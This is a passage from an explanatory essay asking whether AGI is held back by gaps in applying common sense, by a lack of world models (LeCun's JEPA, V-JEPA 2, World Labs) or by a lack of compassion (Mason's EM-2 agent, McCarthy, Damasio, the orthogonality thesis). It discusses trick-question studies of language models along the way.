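For comparison, they asked the same about going for coffee, where walking makes sense if the coffee shop is near. A model that grasped the constraint would prefer driving to the car wash at every distance, so s(d) would always be below zero. None of the seven produced the flat line this implies. Their preference for walking to the car wash faded with distance much as it did for coffee, only from a lower starting point:

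s(d) for the car wash ≈ s(d) for coffee + δ

Here δ is negative and roughly constant for each model. Six of the seven models favored walking at short range and switched to driving between 200 meters and 3 kilometers. For these six, the need to bring the car counted as one more reason to drive, which a short enough distance could outweigh. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, favored driving even at 10 meters. But it barely favored walking for a coffee 10 meters away, so it got the car wash question right mainly because its general tendency to choose walking was weak.

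### Why prompting moved the errors

One possible remedy is to tell the model to think about what the task requires. Li and colleagues tested four such instructions on ten models: think step by step, list the necessary conditions, break the goal into steps, and imagine that the most prominent thing in the question is unavailable. On average, accuracy rose by one to four points on Active questions and fell by more than 40 points on Removed ones.

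They say this happened because all four instructions made models mention the hidden constraint in most of their answers, whether or not it applied. Once a model had mentioned needing to take the car, it tended to recommend driving, even to somebody who only wanted a gift card. This is like making a smoke alarm more sensitive, so that it catches a few more fires but also gives more false alarms. Giving four models a thinking mode had the same effect, whether they could use 256 tokens (word fragments) or 16,384.

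The result is plausible in direction but not in size. The paper reports that Claude Opus 4.6 in thinking mode got almost every Removed question wrong, and it gives one of the model's accuracy scores as −0.02, which is impossible. Faulty grading is the likely cause. HOB used another model to grade the answers, and *The Model Says Walk* reports that this grader could see the hidden constraint. In that paper's own test on new questions, a grader with the same information marked 95 of 96 correct answers to Removed questions as wrong.

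They repeated the experiment with better materials. They wrote 100 new pairs that differ by a word or two, such as "couch" and "lamp" in a question about carrying something home, and had people check every pair before testing any model on it. A simple program recorded the models' choices. Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and model gave a reliable improvement, of four points. Telling DeepSeek R1 to imagine something missing made it apply constraints that were not there 31 points more often. Prompting therefore helps little and can shift errors from one kind of question to the other. The earlier drop of 40 points was probably mostly a grading error.

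Wu and colleagues found that similar instructions helped a great deal. But every request in their collection is impossible, so an instruction that made a model object to everything would also have raised its score.

The new pairs also measure models more fairly. The five strongest of the ten models tested missed a constraint at most 4% of the time. All ten applied constraints that weren't there, in 12% to 39% of cases, compared with 10% for people. The best model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, did about as well as people overall. Models still did worst on questions like the car wash one, where an object has to come along. They got 73% of these right when the constraint applied, compared with at least 92% of every other kind.

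### What this does to the bottleneck claim

Lenat thought that machines lacked common sense because they lacked knowledge, and he spent nearly 40 years supplying it. Missing knowledge does not explain the car wash failure, because models already have the knowledge that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed, and can state it when asked. If common sense is the bottleneck to AGI, the missing part is now mostly the ability to use relevant knowledge.

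Whether that counts as lacking common sense depends on the definition. These models have plenty of common sense by Davis's definition, which is about what a seven-year-old knows. McCarthy's later definition requires a program to act effectively on the information it has, so a model that tells you to walk to the car wash falls short. McCarthy's definition is better here because a model's correct answer when asked whether a car must be at the car wash to get washed does not show that it would have thought of this unaided.

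People also fail to use knowledge they have. More than a quarter of Rapidata's sample said "walk", though they presumably know how car washes work. An AGI should therefore only have to use its knowledge about as reliably as people do, and the best models are already close to that on SimpleBench and on the checked pairs.

This also makes it doubtful that the gap is what delays AGI. The best score on SimpleBench roughly doubled between 2024 and 2026, and GPT-5.4 scored 31 points higher than GPT-4o on BrainBench. Developers achieved these gains by building generally better models, without anything like Cyc. If the gap were a real bottleneck, these scores would have stayed flat while other abilities improved. There is some sign of that on questions where an object has to come along, as the car does in the car wash question, but very little for hidden constraints in general.

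The studies suggest that giving models more facts will not help much. Training would have to reward a model both for respecting a constraint when it applies and for ignoring it when it doesn't. Training only on trick questions would probably teach models to treat ordinary questions as trick questions.

### Do trick questions matter for ordinary work?

One reply is that nobody's job consists of answering trick questions, and that models that get them wrong can still write good software. Marina Danilevsky, a scientist at IBM, questioned the point of getting a model to give the wrong answer, since "you can make a person do that".

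This is largely right about how often such failures happen. Wu and colleagues kept questions that a strong model had got wrong, and they acknowledge that their collection can't show how common the failures are in everyday use. In HOB, models averaged 93% on questions about work and 90% on those about the home, compared with 77% for transportation and 76% for shopping. There were only 27 questions about work, but the pattern makes sense, since office work seldom involves taking a large object somewhere. Work also tends to reveal mistakes. If a coding assistant overlooks a condition, a test will often fail and the assistant can try again, whereas a model answering a one-line question gets a single attempt.

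But the instructions in ordinary work are long, which adds a difficulty that trick questions lack. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the car wash question with short instructions for structured reasoning, and the model said "drive" 100 times out of 100. The study then placed the same instructions inside two longer prompts of the kind companies use in their products. With one, the model was right 6 times out of 20, and with the other it was never right. The study tested only one model on one question, but its result fits the finding that a single irrelevant sentence made all 14 of Li's models worse. A model that passes a test on a clean question may therefore do worse once a company has built it into a product.

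The failures matter most when people have no warning that advice is wrong before they act on it. For example, someone who asks where to pick up a prescription may get directions to the nearest pharmacy and learn only at the counter that it doesn't stock the drug.

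## World models and common sense about the physical world

Language models learned most of what they know about car washes by reading, and Yann LeCun thinks no system can properly understand the physical world that way. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, when he left to start his own company. He holds that common sense is a set of world models, which people and animals learn by watching the world and acting in it.

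A world model is a system's internal means of predicting what will happen next, including the effects of its own actions. 蒋 (2026), in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, a Chinese version of a New Scientist article, traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik. He proposed in 1943 that people carry a small model of reality in their heads and try out actions on it first. LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, discuss a version that takes the state of the world and an action and predicts the next state:

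sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ)

Here sₜ is the current state of the world, aₜ is a possible action, and f is the world model. If you imagine yanking the cloth off a laid table, your world model predicts broken cups, so you leave the cloth alone. To plan, a system runs many possible actions through f and picks the ones whose predicted result comes closest to its goal. LeCun says a plain language model can't plan like this, because it produces one word after another without searching for the best outcome. Some newer systems generate many candidate answers and have a second network choose among them, which he calls a very primitive form of search.

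### What LeCun means by common sense

LeCun set out his view in a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, and summarized it in slides that year: "Common sense is a collection of models of the world" (LeCun, 2022). Meta AI's preview of the paper said these models indicate what is likely, what is plausible and what is impossible. Lenat's staff recorded in Cyc, as a sentence, that animals have heads, whereas for LeCun, knowing this would mean expecting a horse that walks behind a barn to still have its head when it comes out the other side.

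Babies test such expectations. LeCun says that most six-month-olds haven't worked out that everything falls, but ten-month-olds have. Between those ages, a baby in a highchair will throw one toy after another on the floor and watch each one drop. A helium balloon fascinates babies of this age because it breaks the rule they thought they had learned.

LeCun claims that world models are both necessary for human-level AI and the bottleneck to it. In later slides, LeCun (2024) lists them among the things AI is missing, along with memory, reasoning and planning at several levels of detail, so he does not think a world model alone would be enough. He avoids the term AGI because he thinks human intelligence is specialized, and points out that a $30 gadget can beat you at chess. But he has no doubt that machines will one day match people in every domain, and AGI as most people use the term requires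 no more than that.

### Four years of looking and 400,000 years of reading

LeCun's best-known argument against learning from text compares a language model with a small child. He repeated it in Paris in July 2026, in a talk that Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, describes. The biggest models read about 10¹⁴ bytes of text, which would take a person some 400,000 years. A four-year-old has taken in about as much through the eyes alone:

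16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 nerve fibers × 1 byte per second ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

In an earlier version, which the data scientist Le (2025) reproduces in *Model Distillation*, the child had received 50 times as much data as the model. That version assumed ten bytes per second for each optic nerve fiber and only about 10¹³ bytes of text. The gap has since disappeared, partly because models now train on more text and partly because LeCun cut his estimate for the optic nerve by a factor of ten.

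A bigger problem is that bytes don't measure how much there is to learn. By this measure, a child who stares at the ceiling for an hour takes in about seven gigabytes, as much as several thousand books, and learns almost nothing. LeCun replies that repetitive data is what a system needs if it learns by predicting one part of its input from the rest, as both language models and his own systems do. That's a good reason to train on video, but it doesn't establish how many bytes of video are worth one byte of text.

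Blind children make the comparison harder to defend. In IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, LeCun says that they get their data through touch. But children can touch only what is within reach, and blind children still grow up with plenty of common sense, including about clouds and airplanes, which they can only have learned about from what people tell them. So a huge quantity of visual data can't be essential to common sense. Blind and sighted children both handle things and find out what happens, which fits LeCun's view that common sense comes partly from acting. But both also have people talking to them, which suggests that language supplies more common sense than he allows.

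### Predicting a summary instead of pixels

LeCun worked on predicting video for at least ten years before language models took off. He hoped that a system that could predict video would have to learn that the world has three dimensions and that objects move independently. Text turned out to be much easier to predict. The number of words is limited, so a language model can assign a probability to every word that might come next, but nobody knows how to do this for every possible frame of a video. Much of the detail in a frame also can't be predicted from earlier frames. When a glass falls off a table, you know that it will break, but not where each splinter will land.

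LeCun's solution is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It predicts a summary of the missing part of its input, and the summary can leave out whatever is unpredictable. He compares this to the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume and temperature without specifying where each molecule is.

V-JEPA applies this method to video. *Recurrent Video Masked Autoencoders* (2025) describes a setup that uses clips of 16 frames, each 224 pixels square. Training goes like this:

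1. Cut the clip into blocks that are two frames long and 16 pixels square, which makes 8 × 14 × 14 = 1,568 blocks.
2. Hide a large share of the blocks, such as those that show a ball rolling across the floor.
3. Pass the visible blocks through a neural network, the context encoder, which turns them into lists of numbers.
4. Have a second network, the predictor, use those numbers to guess the lists that would describe the hidden blocks.
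5. Pass the complete clip through a third network, the target encoder, to get the actual lists for the hidden blocks.
6. Adjust the context encoder and the predictor so that the guesses come closer to the actual lists, and repeat with another clip.

The quantity that training reduces is the total difference between guesses and targets,

L = Σᵢ |ẑᵢ − zᵢ|

where ẑᵢ is the predictor's guess for hidden block i and zᵢ is the target encoder's list. No pixels appear in it. If the color of the carpet behind the ball doesn't help with prediction, the encoders are free to drop it.

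They are also free to drop everything. If the encoders gave the same list of numbers for every video, the guesses would always be right and the system would have learned nothing. LeCun calls this "collapse" and considers it the main difficulty with the method. V-JEPA's defense is to avoid training the target encoder directly. After each step, the target encoder's parameters move slightly toward the context encoder's:

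θ(target) ← m · θ(target) + (1 − m) · θ(context)

Here m is just under 1, so the target changes slowly. This rule of thumb happens to work, but researchers would like a more robust method. *LeVJEPA* (2026) presents a way to train on video without such heuristics.

### What V-JEPA 2 can do

Meta released V-JEPA 2, the fullest public demonstration of the method, in June 2025. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), it was trained on more than a million hours of internet video. It could then name the action in 77.3% of clips from a collection showing people doing simple things with objects, such as pushing or dropping them. It scored 39.7%, with five guesses allowed, on a test of predicting what cooks would do next from video filmed by cameras they wore.

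The researchers then trained a version that takes actions into account. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports that this took only 62 hours of unlabeled video of robot arms. They gave the robot a picture of the goal. The model predicted the results of many possible movements, and the arm made the movement whose predicted result was closest to the goal:

choose a to minimize |f(s, a) − s(goal)|

This worked on robot arms in places the model had never seen, without any practice at the task. Meta reported success rates of 65% to 80% for picking up unfamiliar objects and putting them down elsewhere, though people had to supply pictures of the steps in between. That is a strong result from 62 hours of robot video, and it supports LeCun's claim that a system can learn something useful for acting just by watching. But moving a cup is much easier than clearing a dinner table, and even an 80% success rate would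 be too low for a waiter's job.

V-JEPA 2 did worse on three new tests of physical understanding that Meta published alongside it. One of them, IntPhys 2, uses videos of possible and impossible events, such as an object that passes behind a screen and never comes out. People scored 85% to 95% across the three tests. The best models, including V-JEPA 2, were well behind, and on IntPhys 2 video models did little better than guessing. A million hours of video had not reliably taught them that hidden objects continue to exist, which babies learn in their first year. These scores are from mid-2025, and Meta's researchers have since produced V-JEPA 2.1, which is designed to capture finer detail.

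It is also unclear how a JEPA should decide what to leave out. Randall Balestriero, who has built such systems with LeCun, told New Scientist that the biggest unknown is how to tell whether the summaries keep the useful information. Davis and Marcus's imagined robot waiter shows why this is hard. Its summary of a wineglass can usually leave out small dark specks, but not a dead cockroach. This is again Bar-Hillel's problem of picking out the relevant facts.

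LeCun and Balestriero published new evidence for their side on October 29, 2026. Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, reports that they found a small model with good training data represents the world better than a language model 660 times its size. This suggests that their way of learning is far more efficient, but it does not show that a language model could never learn the same things.

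### AMI Labs and World Labs

LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, is pursuing this approach. AMI stands for "advanced machine intelligence", his preferred alternative to AGI. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) puts the company's funding at $1.03 billion. It has worked with partners in manufacturing and medicine, but according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), one of its vice presidents said in September that it was still in a "research and building phase". He would not discuss products.

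World Labs, which the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li co-founded in 2024, already has products. Its latest model can turn a handful of photographs into a three-dimensional scene and show it from new angles in up to a minute of video (World Labs, *Atlas*, 2026). The company expects people to use it for visual effects and for simulations that help robots plan. In September 2026 the chipmaker AMD agreed to buy World Labs for $8.2 billion (Oreskovic, *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li*, 2026). AMD will pay entirely in shares and expects to complete the deal by the end of the year (Lilly, *AMD To Buy Fei-Fei Li's World Labs For $8.2B*, 2026).

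The two companies agree that AI should learn about space and objects from more than text, but they disagree about how. Atlas generates images, which LeCun thinks is the wrong task for training a world model. The sums involved are also weak evidence about what AGI requires, because a system that builds convincing scenes for films and games could easily be worth $8.2 billion even if AGI didn't need such a system.

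### A name for whatever AI lacks

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, complains that "world model" has come to stand for whatever current AI lacks. According to 蒋, she worries that the industry will use the term for every gap between today's systems and AGI. If people use it that way, it is trivially true that AGI needs a world model. No progress could disprove the claim that AI lacks one, because any ability machines acquired would stop counting as part of it. Similarly, when a machine passes a test of common sense, people can stop counting what it tested as common sense.

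Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* defines world models more strictly, as "compressed, simulatable models of how aspects of the world work" that capture causes and yield predictions. A weather-forecasting program might qualify, but only for the weather. The AI researcher Stuart Russell dates the field's use of such limited world models to the 1950s.

The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum thinks people don't have a single world model either. MIT News quotes him as saying that we can "run many different models depending on the context, task and goal". A cook might use one model to judge whether a pan is too hot to touch and another to predict whether the guests will like the soup. Tenenbaum says people also reason with models of what others are thinking, and he doubts that making today's world models bigger will reproduce all this. Mitchell adds that current systems lack a reliable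 sense of what they do and don't know. On either view, AGI would need more than a good model of the physical world.

Asking what a system can predict is therefore more useful than asking whether it has a world model. LeCun's view then becomes the testable claim that models which learn mainly from text will keep making worse physical predictions than people do.

### Maps inside language models

Some evidence suggests that networks trained only on sequences of symbols build models of what the symbols describe. In one experiment, researchers trained a small network on lists of moves in the board game Othello without giving it the rules or a description of the board. They could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal numbers. When they altered those numbers, the network produced moves that were legal on the altered board. Other researchers have found that language models represent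 roughly where cities are.

Mitchell (2025), in *Evidence For (and Against) Emergent World Models in LLM*, accepted that there was some evidence for world models in networks trained on narrow subjects such as Othello and chess, but also evidence that these networks rely on large "bags of heuristics". She found no strong evidence that language models in general have world models. In a 2024 study that illustrates her concern, researchers trained a network on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. It gave good routes between two points, but it did badly when it had to take a detour, and its answers implied a street map with streets that don't exist.

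That network was trained only on directions, so it is weak evidence about what a much larger model can do. But it does show that good answers to ordinary questions don't prove a model has an accurate map. The experiment that varied the distance to the car wash is better evidence about language models. Most of the models chose between walking and driving based on the distance, so they were apparently weighing reasons without simulating the trip, at least on that question.

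The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* raises a different objection to the Othello result, which is that you can play a full game of Othello with pen and paper, but you can't sweep a floor that way. A network can recover the board from a list of moves that fully describes it, but no text fully describes how hard to grip a wet plate.

Leading models now train on images and often video as well as text, so arguments about the limits of learning from text apply to them less and less. Quanta Magazine reports that Google DeepMind and OpenAI expect world models to emerge from such mixed training. LeCun replies that cutting video into pieces and treating them like words doesn't work very well. Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models* describes errors consistent with his view. In one generated video, a dog runs behind a love seat and its collar disappears, and the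 love seat then becomes a sofa.

DeepMind's Dreamer 4, from September 2025, is evidence against LeCun's view that predicting pixels is a mistake. It learned from recordings of people playing the video game Minecraft by trying to reproduce what they saw. It then practiced inside its own model of the game and learned to mine diamonds, which takes thousands of actions. Danijar Hafner, who led the project, says it predicts in an abstract form even though it learns from pixels, so the two approaches may be closer than LeCun suggests. However, Minecraft is a world of large, tidy blocks, and a real kitchen contains far more that nobody can predict.

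LeCun could also be right about physical understanding but wrong that it is the bottleneck to AGI. AGI has to match people at mental tasks, and some definitions leave out physical skill. An accountant needs to know that a paper receipt can get wet, but doesn't need to be able to catch one in the wind. People who have never been able to walk or pick things up reason well about doors and cupboards, which suggests that a mind doesn't need much physical practice. And some people who think AI needs a body reject world models. Rodney Brooks, who criticized Cyc for lacking a body, argued in 1991 that "the world is its own best model", as *No World Model, No General AI* recounts.

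### Robots and cars

LeCun often says that any 17-year-old can learn to drive in 20 hours and that any ten-year-old can clear a dinner table without practice. Machines have made much more progress on driving than on clearing tables. Waymo has carried passengers in Phoenix without anyone at the wheel since 2020, and by 2025 it was doing so in several American cities. Its cars use laser sensors, detailed maps and data from many millions of miles of driving.

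LeCun can fairly say that this is nothing like how a teenager learns to drive. The teenager's 20 hours of practice come after 17 years of watching things move, which is where LeCun thinks the world model comes from. But if AGI only has to perform as well as people, however slowly it learns, a car that needed a million times as much practice still counts as able to drive. Slow learning becomes an obstacle when there are too many different tasks to collect that much practice for each.

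Housework is like that, because every kitchen is different. Wang Xingxing, the founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, said in August 2026 that the biggest bottleneck for robots was that they generalize poorly, according to 文汇报's *李飞飞、杨立昆纷纷入局，AI“下一个必争之地”会诞生人类智能吗？* (2026). Hafner is more optimistic. He believes researchers already have the right framework for robots that fold laundry and put away dishes, and now need more data, more computing power and wider deployment.

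A robot may be clumsy because of its motors or sense of touch rather than a lack of common sense. Researchers can find out by having a person operate it by remote control. If the person can load the dishwasher through the robot's cameras and hands, the hardware is good enough and the software is at fault. Some companies have built remote control into their products. When 1X began taking orders for its home robot NEO in October 2025, it planned to have its staff take over remotely for chores the robot had not yet learned. Recordings of those chores add to the training data that Hafner says is missing.

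## Mason's EM-2 agent and the case for compassionate intelligence

While LeCun thinks AI lacks an understanding of the physical world, Cindy Mason thinks it lacks compassion. In a paper for a workshop of AAAI, the main American association for AI research, she wrote that human-level AI "will require much more than just common sense about the world". She titled a 2010 paper *The Logical Road to Human Level AI Leads to a Dead End*. McCarthy had pursued the logical approach for half a century, and Mason knew his work first-hand. According to the profile *Compassionate Artificial Intelligence*, she treated bone marrow patients at Stanford Hospital with a therapy based on compassionate touch, then worked with McCarthy's AI group to apply what she had learned there to AI.

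In *Artificial Compassion*, posted in 2021, Mason says that a device with compassionate intelligence has a stake in you as well as in its task.

### How EM-2 works

EM-2 is a software agent that Mason wrote as a first step toward such a device. Mason (2015) explains in *Engineering Kindness* that she wanted to build practical programs that take people's feelings into account when making decisions, not to imitate empathy or consciousness. She does not assume that EM-2 has feelings.

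Cyc's language had predicates such as *loves(x, y)* for stating facts about people. EM-2 has predicates for what it and others feel as well as for what they believe, and it can combine them. Suppose it helped a woman called Ana with her household bills, a few days after her father died. In simplified notation, its memory might contain:

believes(agent, overdue(electricity bill))
believes(agent, feels(Ana, grief))
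feels(agent, concern for Ana)

The agent then uses what Mason calls affective inference, commonsense reasoning that involves feelings. Given a rule that grieving people find paperwork hard, it could conclude that a reminder would upset Ana.

Feelings change, so the agent also has to keep its memory up to date. Programmers have long done this with truth maintenance systems, which record the reasons for each belief and drop the belief when those reasons no longer hold. If the agent believes Ana is at home because her car is outside, it stops believing this when the car leaves. Mason's version, the "irrational" truth maintenance system or I-TMS, does the same for feelings and also settles conflicts between feelings and thoughts. For example, the overdue bill is a reason to remind Ana today, but concern for her is a reason to wait. In the workshop paper, the agent resolves such conflicts according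 to its personality, so a businesslike agent would send the reminder and a gentle one would wait. By 2010, Mason had added social knowledge, cultural knowledge and logic to the factors that determine the outcome.

This makes sense for choosing what to do, since two kind people might also disagree about when to mention the bill. It makes less sense for choosing what to believe, because whether the bill is overdue doesn't depend on anyone's personality. An agent that forgot the bill because the subject was painful wouldn't help Ana.

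Mason took the idea that emotion comes before logical thought from the philosopher David Hume and from Vipassana, an Indian meditation practice in which people observe their own thoughts and feelings.

### Seven steps and a refused pill

*Artificial Compassion* starts with simple robots and builds up to a compassionate one. Mason had worked at NASA with three robots that reacted directly to their sensors, like insects. They got stuck in dead ends because they had no memory of which way they had just turned. Adding a "think" step with a memory fixes this, and she puts assistants such as Siri and Alexa at that level. But a robot at this level has only its own perspective, with no model of itself or anyone else.

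Mason's compassionate robot runs a seven-step loop. Suppose it reminds an old man called Tom to take his pills at eight each morning, and today he tells it to go away.

1. The robot takes in information from its sensors, from people and from other programs. It registers Tom's sharp tone, and a message from his daughter that his brother died in the night.
2. It updates its model of itself, other people and the world. The model now includes a bereaved Tom.
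3. It thinks and feels in parallel. The thinking part finds that Tom can safely take the pills as late as ten. The feeling part finds that a cheerful second reminder would hurt him.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the model settles. On the second pass it concludes that Tom was probably not refusing the pills themselves, so it doesn't need to call a nurse.
5. Before acting, it considers how the action will affect Tom, and chooses its words, volume and tone of voice accordingly.
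6. It tells him quietly that it is sorry about his brother and that the pills can wait until ten.
7. It goes back to step 1. If Tom snaps that he doesn't want to discuss his brother, that becomes new input.

The loop specifies what each step should produce but gives much less detail about how to produce it. Someone still has to design a way for the robot to work out, from everything it knows about Tom, that a death in the family explains why he refused his pill. This is Bar-Hillel's problem of picking out the relevant facts. Language models now do a lot of this without separate components for thinking and feeling. If you tell one that Tom's brother died, it will usually suggest a gentler reminder.

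### A design without a test

Mason describes *Artificial Compassion* as "not an empirical study", and the papers on EM-2 also present a design but don't test the claim that human-level AI needs compassion. A test would at least have to compare agents with and without the feeling component on a wide range of tasks, including some that don't involve feelings.

The evidence she does cite is about people. For example, wounds heal more slowly in couples who fight a lot, and warm contact with a partner is associated with a calmer heart. She reports that patients who received the touch therapy after stem cell transplants recovered 21 days sooner on average. Even if all of this is right, it shows that compassion benefits those who receive it, not that it makes those who give it more intelligent.

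Mason comes closer to an argument about intelligence when she suggests that compassion might be the highest form of human intelligence, because it strengthens both thinking and the relationships people need to survive. That would make compassion valuable but not necessary, since a person can lack the highest form of intelligence and still be very intelligent. In 2015 she also grants that not all AI needs such features and that developers can choose them where they make sense. This is compatible with her claim about human-level AI, which doesn't cover simpler systems such as spam filters. But it fits better with treating compassion as a good design choice than as a requirement for general intelligence.

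### McCarthy against robot emotions

McCarthy had already taken nearly the opposite position in *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States* (1995). He agreed with Mason that robots need self-knowledge, and thought a robot would need to know a great deal about its own mental state, but he argued against giving robots human-like emotions. The blog post *Giving Artificial Intelligence the (Freudian) Slip* (2011) reproduces his passage on emotions.

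McCarthy was answering Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher, who had argued in 1981 that any sufficiently intelligent robot would automatically have emotions somewhat like ours. He thought emotions work by controlling which ideas enter a person's mind. Anger, for example, brings up ideas about the person you are angry with and ways to attack them. Since everyday conclusions can change when another fact comes to mind, an angry person may reach a conclusion they would reject when calm. A programmer could imitate this by giving a robot a number for its level of fear and letting that number affect which sentences enter its short-term memory. But this would take special effort, so human-like emotions would not be a by-product of intelligence.

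He also thought it would be a mistake. A robot that has to respond to danger should treat that response as one goal to weigh against its others, instead of panicking. And if robots looked sad or bored, people, starting with children, would begin to treat them as persons. He added, "Human society is complicated enough already."

McCarthy objected to emotion that takes over a robot's thinking, which EM-2's explicit statements about Ana's grief don't do. The kind of robot he wanted could contain the same statements and have Ana's welfare as a goal. The I-TMS is harder to reconcile with his view, at least in the version where personality overrules logic. Language models give some support to his narrower claim that emotions don't come automatically with intelligence. They do skilled intellectual work, and nobody had to build them a counterpart of hormones, though researchers disagree about whether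 they have anything like feelings.

The AI researcher Murray Shanahan sees no obvious reason why human-level intelligence should require the capacity for suffering and joy, even though the two go together in people.

### Patients who could not decide

The best evidence that emotion helps people reason comes from the neurologist Antonio Damasio. In *Descartes' Error* (1994) he describes a man he calls Elliot, who lost part of his frontal lobes when surgeons removed a brain tumor. Elliot still did well on tests of intelligence and memory, but he could spend a whole afternoon deciding whether to sort some papers by date or by size. He lost his job and then his savings, and he talked about it without seeming to mind. Damasio argued that past experience attaches feelings to our options, so that most of them look bad before we have thought about them. He thought Elliot lacked these feelings and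 so had to weigh every option.

Damasio's group tested this with a card game. Players choose cards from four decks. Two decks pay $100 a card but also carry penalties that average $1,250 for every ten cards, and the other two pay $50 a card with penalties of $250:

10 × $100 − $1,250 = −$250
10 × $50 − $250 = +$250

Healthy players eventually moved to the $50 decks. Patients with damage like Elliot's kept returning to the $100 decks. In a 1997 version, healthy players began to sweat before reaching for a bad deck, even though they could not yet explain what was wrong with it. Three of the six patients worked out which decks were bad and still chose them.

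The sweating may not show that unconscious feelings guided the players' choices. In 2004 the psychologists Tiago Maia and James McClelland questioned players more carefully and found that they usually knew which decks were better by the time they started choosing them. The patients who knew which decks were better but chose badly anyway are harder to explain this way. They resemble the language models that could state that a car has to be at the car wash but still recommended walking.

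In *Affective Computing* (1997), MIT computer scientist Rosalind Picard used Damasio's work to argue that computers may need emotional abilities of their own to be truly intelligent. A speaker on HRI Podcast's *The Sad Robot* (2022) compares feelings to the weather because they are always present, and says they constantly affect what people pay attention to and even whether they get out of bed.

Marvin Minsky saw emotions as part of thought rather than an addition to it, telling the Academy of Achievement that an emotional state is "just a particular way of thinking". In a draft of *The Emotion Machine*, Minsky (2005) describes Charles, a man who has fallen in love and calls his sweetheart flawless. Minsky translates this as "I've abandoned my critical faculties." In the section *Seeing a Mind as a Cloud of Resources*, he proposes that the brain contains selectors that switch groups of mental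 resources on and off. Anger, for example, switches on speed and aggression and switches off careful planning and empathy.

McCarthy and Minsky therefore had similar ideas about what emotions do but disagreed about whether to copy them. On both accounts, emotions might also help a mind pick out the relevant facts. Fear makes a person look for the exits and ignore the wallpaper, almost without thinking. A general system needs some way to do this, but it doesn't have to be emotion. A chess program scores each position and stops searching when its time is up, so it never gets stuck as Elliot did.

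This argument is also not specific to compassion. Anger and greed rank options and end deliberation too, so if intelligence needs something that functions like emotion, a spiteful machine could meet that requirement.

### Does caring make an agent more intelligent?

*Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues, 2022) makes the bolder claim that care drives intelligence. Thomas Doctor is a scholar of Buddhism, and his co-authors include the biologist Michael Levin. The paper defines stress as the gap between how things are for an agent and how they would ideally be. Care is concern for relieving stress, and intelligence is the capacity to find ways of relieving it. On these definitions, a thermostat set to 21 degrees in a room at 18 degrees has a small amount of stress and acts to relieve it.

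They compare agents by the largest goals each can pursue, which they call its cognitive light cone. A bacterium tries to manage the sugar around it. A dog has wider concerns but probably can't care about something that will happen 100 miles away in two months. People can care about what happens after they die. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) uses the same idea and describes feedback between an agent's intelligence and its "radius of care".

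The step from care to compassion comes when an agent starts to respond to the stress of others. One way to write this is

total stress = S(self) + λ · S(others)

where S is the gap for each party and λ is how much the agent minds about other people's. For a purely selfish agent, λ is zero. Doctor and colleagues argue that adding other agents' stress to one's goals "necessarily" widens the light cone and increases intelligence. They see an example in the cells of the body, which pass signals to each other through tiny channels. A signal carries no label showing which cell it came from, so an injury to one cell affects its neighbors as if it were their own. The cells cooperate because the self they are protecting has grown, and together they can build an organ, which no single cell could have as a goal.

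The most extreme case is the Bodhisattva's vow in Buddhism, a commitment to seek awakening for the sake of all sentient life. The paper recommends the vow as a design principle for AI.

"Necessarily" is too strong, though an agent that has to look after others plausibly faces harder problems and may learn more from them. Wanting to end all wars does not make anyone better at ending them, and Doctor and colleagues say that an agent can care about things it has no way of reaching. They define intelligence as the capacity to find relief, and a bigger goal gives the agent more to want relief from without increasing that capacity.

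The formula also works when λ is negative. A torturer must track a victim's suffering as closely as a doctor tracks a patient's. A conqueror planning a thousand-year empire also has an enormous light cone. So the argument supports having large goals and paying attention to other minds, but it leaves open whether the agent is kind.

### Priorities, perception and motive

"Compassion" has at least three meanings in these arguments: a way of setting priorities, skill at reading feelings, and a motive to help. Whether AGI needs compassion depends on which meaning is used.

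Every general system needs a way to set priorities, because it will have more things it could do than time to do them. Elliot shows what happens to a person who loses this ability. But a system can set priorities by profit or by the order in which requests arrive, and calling that compassion would be misleading.

An AGI also needs skill at reading feelings, for the same reason it needs common sense. It has to match people at tasks that include comforting a child and noticing that a customer is about to lose patience. Much of this skill already counts as common sense by Davis's definition. Researchers have measured it mostly with theory-of-mind tests. The skill does not imply goodwill, since con artists depend on it too.

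Most people understand compassion as a motive to help, and general intelligence doesn't require compassion in this sense. Psychopaths show little concern for others, but many have ordinary intelligence. In a 2003 study by Rebecca Richell and colleagues, psychopathic prisoners could judge what people were feeling from photographs of their eyes about as well as other prisoners could. Other studies have found that people with psychopathic traits are worse at recognizing fear, and they often make reckless decisions that hurt themselves, so they may lack something besides concern. Still, a psychopath who runs a company has general intelligence.

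The forum post *Not just for therapy chatbots* reports that psychopaths make up about 1% of the population but 15% to 25% of prisoners. Preventing this kind of harm is a good reason to want AI to care about people, but prison statistics don't show whether people who don't care about others are less able.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the general principle in 2012 as the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A planning system of the kind LeCun describes shows why this is plausible. Besides its world model f, it has a separate function U that judges how good each predicted result would be:

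choose a to maximize U(f(s, a))

If you replace U with −U, the system pursues the worst results instead of the best, but f stays just as accurate. A chess program altered in this way would use all its chess knowledge to lose.

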